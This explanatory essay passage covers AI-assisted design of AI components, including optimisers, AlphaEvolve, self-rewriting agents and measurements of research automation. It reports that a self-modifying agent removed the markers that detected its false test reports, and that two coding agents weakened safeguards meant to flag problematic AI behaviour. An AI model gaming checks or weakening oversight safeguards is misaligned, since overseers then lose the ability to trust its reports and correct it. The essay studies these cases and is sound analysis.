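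The most successful new optimiser of the following years was a human design. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon in 2024. Most of the weights in a transformer form matrices, and Muon treats each matrix as a whole. It takes a running average of the matrix's gradients, $M$, and splits it into standard factors:

$$M=U\Sigma V^{\top}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\text{update}\propto UV^{\top}$$

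The matrix $\Sigma$ gives the strength of the gradient in each direction. A few directions tend to dominate, and removing $\Sigma$ makes the update equally strong in every direction. A short sequence of matrix multiplications approximates the result quickly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, found that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, a common version of Adam. In 2025 it used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion weights.

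Muon contains no knowledge of language, and people can explain what it does, though researchers are still studying why equal updates help so much. Its advantage may shrink with scale. A Stanford team that tuned all the optimisers carefully found that the best ones, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on a model with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast on one with 1.2 billion. An AI system that ranked optimisers on small models could easily overestimate how much the best ones would speed up training on larger models.

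No well-known experiment has compared VeLO, a learned optimiser, with Muon, a designed one, at the scale of Kimi K2, so the comparison between the two kinds is indirect. The largest laboratories rarely publish their training methods, and one of them may already be using an optimiser that its own AI agents found.

Machines can also search for optimisers in the form of code. In 2023 a team at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles, started from AdamW and let an evolutionary search change the program, keeping the versions that trained small networks best. After the researchers had removed redundant lines, the result was Lion. It changes the weights $w$ according to

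$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\left[\operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g\big)+\lambda w\right]$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $m$ is a running average of past gradients, and $\eta$, $\beta_1$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Lion uses only the sign of each average, so every weight moves by the same amount apart from the last term, which shrinks large weights. In Google's tests it cut the compute needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five. For language models it was about as good as AdamW or slightly better.

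Lion is simpler than the human design from which the search started. Within a year, other researchers had proved that it minimises the error while keeping every weight within a fixed limit set by $\lambda$. SwiGLU, which a person designed, went six years without a comparable explanation. So machine-made designs are not necessarily harder to understand than human ones. Lion's case suggests that what the machine searches over matters more, because a search over short programs produces something people can analyse, while a search over network weights usually doesn't.

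### AlphaEvolve and algorithms that people can check

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies such a search to many kinds of problems. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Language models propose changes, the scoring function tests them, and the system keeps the best programs to build on. People therefore decide what counts as success, and the method works only where a program can measure it.

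Matrix multiplication is a good example, because people worked on it for decades and it takes up most of the compute in neural networks. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the obvious way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A trick that Volker Strassen published in 1969 reduces this to 49. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, turned the search for better methods into a game, as *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* explains. The board is a three-dimensional array $\mathcal{T}$ that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts an array built from three lists of numbers and stands for one multiplication. When the board contains only zeros, the player has found

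$$\mathcal{T}=\sum_{t=1}^{R}u^{(t)}\otimes v^{(t)}\otimes w^{(t)}$$

which is a correct algorithm with $R$ multiplications. Each move costs a point, so the player learns to use as few as possible.

In 2022 AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where $1+1=0$. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for complex numbers, the first improvement on Strassen in that setting in 56 years. Mathematicians soon found a version with 48 that doesn't need complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's developers also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth.

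AlphaTensor uses an opaque network, but it outputs a list of additions and multiplications that anyone can check by expanding the sums. People can predict what the algorithm will do on every input, which they can't do for most hand-written software. They may still have no intuition for why 48 multiplications are enough, but a guarantee that a component works usually matters more than intuition to someone who wants to rely on it.

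AlphaEvolve also improved the training of Gemini, the language model it runs on. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces, which made them 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress. AI systems were already designing readable parts of AI systems in 2025, but this gain was small.

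### Agents that rewrite their own workflows

In 2024 Clune worked on automatic design with Shengran Hu and Cong Lu. They had a language model write workflows for other copies of a language model. It wrote each new workflow in Python, tested it and added it to an archive of earlier ones. The workflows it found beat hand-written ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading test and 14.4 percentage points on a mathematics test.

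The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, lets a coding agent change its own code. The agent proposes a change to its tools or procedure, and the system keeps the new version if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks the agent solved rose from 20% to 50%. The agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files and added a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them, while the weights of the underlying language model stayed the same.

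The starting agent was deliberately simple, which makes the improvement look larger. Anthropic had reported 49% for the same model in a simple harness written by its engineers, on a somewhat different sample of tasks. The automatic search therefore only roughly matched a competent human design. In later experiments on hand-written workflows, strong models gained little from an elaborate harness. If that also holds for machine-written workflows, AI might become better than people at designing harnesses just as the design stops making much difference.

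Because the agent's changes were ordinary code, its developers could see how it cheated. In an experiment meant to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had run tests, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers used to detect false reports. They found the cause by reading the code and the logs, which would have been much harder to do with a network's weights.

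### How much AI research do AI systems do?

The forecast that AI will design AI covers whole research programmes as well as single components. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much work the company's researchers delegate to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

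OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents are not the only possible explanation. The estimates are also for single tasks, while research projects consist of many. If a project needed ten tasks of two to four hours, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete all ten unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. At 95% per task, it would succeed about 60% of the time. Real agents can retry and tasks are not independent, but the example shows why people can remain necessary while agents do much of the work, and why that could change quickly.

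Completing a task also differs from deciding what to build. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas in the sample they discussed for GPT-6 Astra. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the main stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

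Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar weakness when it gave models its own work, including planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it applies to its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest model, scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, but none of the six models met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

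Reusing ideas is a serious weakness if AI is meant to invent the next transformer. It is less serious for a search like AlphaEvolve's, which can make progress by testing thousands of variations on known ideas. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past growth in algorithmic efficiency to small improvements that add up. If they are right, agents without original ideas could still take over most of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute most of the growth to the transformer and one scaling rule. In that case, such agents would speed up the small improvements but not the major advances that matter most.

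AI agents already seem to be speeding up progress somewhat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous rate (summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

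These measurements don't cover whether people understand what the agents produce. Most of it is code, which people can read in principle. But The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and a researcher supervising that much activity cannot read everything it produces. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards that were supposed to flag problematic AI behaviour. People could lose their understanding of AI systems this way even if every component stayed readable.

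### Observations that would decide between the forecasts

The table lists results that would count strongly for or against each forecast.

| Forecast | Would confirm it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do the designing | Laboratories adopt architectures and training methods that agents proposed, tested and selected, with people setting only the goal | Agents complete nearly all assigned tasks for several years, but the important ideas still come from people |
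| AI's designs will win | A machine-made design beats the best human one at several scales, with equal compute for tuning, and its advantage does not shrink | Machine-made designs keep winning on small models and losing on large ones |
| People will understand the designs less | Engineers predict the failures of machine-made components less well than those of human-made components with similar performance | Engineers do equally well with both, or searches limited to readable code match searches over networks |

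Credit for ideas will be hard to assign when a researcher and an agent have discussed a problem for days. A laboratory could get a clearer answer by reserving some of its compute for projects in which people choose only the goal, and comparing the results with those of its ordinary projects.

A fair comparison of machine-made and human designs would also count the compute used in the search. The 4,000 chip-months used to train VeLO might be worthwhile for an optimiser that saves 10% on every later training run in the world, but not for one that a single university uses. The comparison should count the compute behind human designs too, including failed experiments, which papers rarely report.

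The forecast about understanding is the easiest to test now, because researchers can run the same search twice, once to find a short program and once to train a network, with equal compute and the same scoring function. DiscoRL's task would suit this well, since the best existing rule is a network and good human-written rules are available for comparison. The difference in performance would show how much is lost by requiring a machine-made learning rule to be readable. If it were small, developers could let AI systems do the designing and still require designs that people can read.
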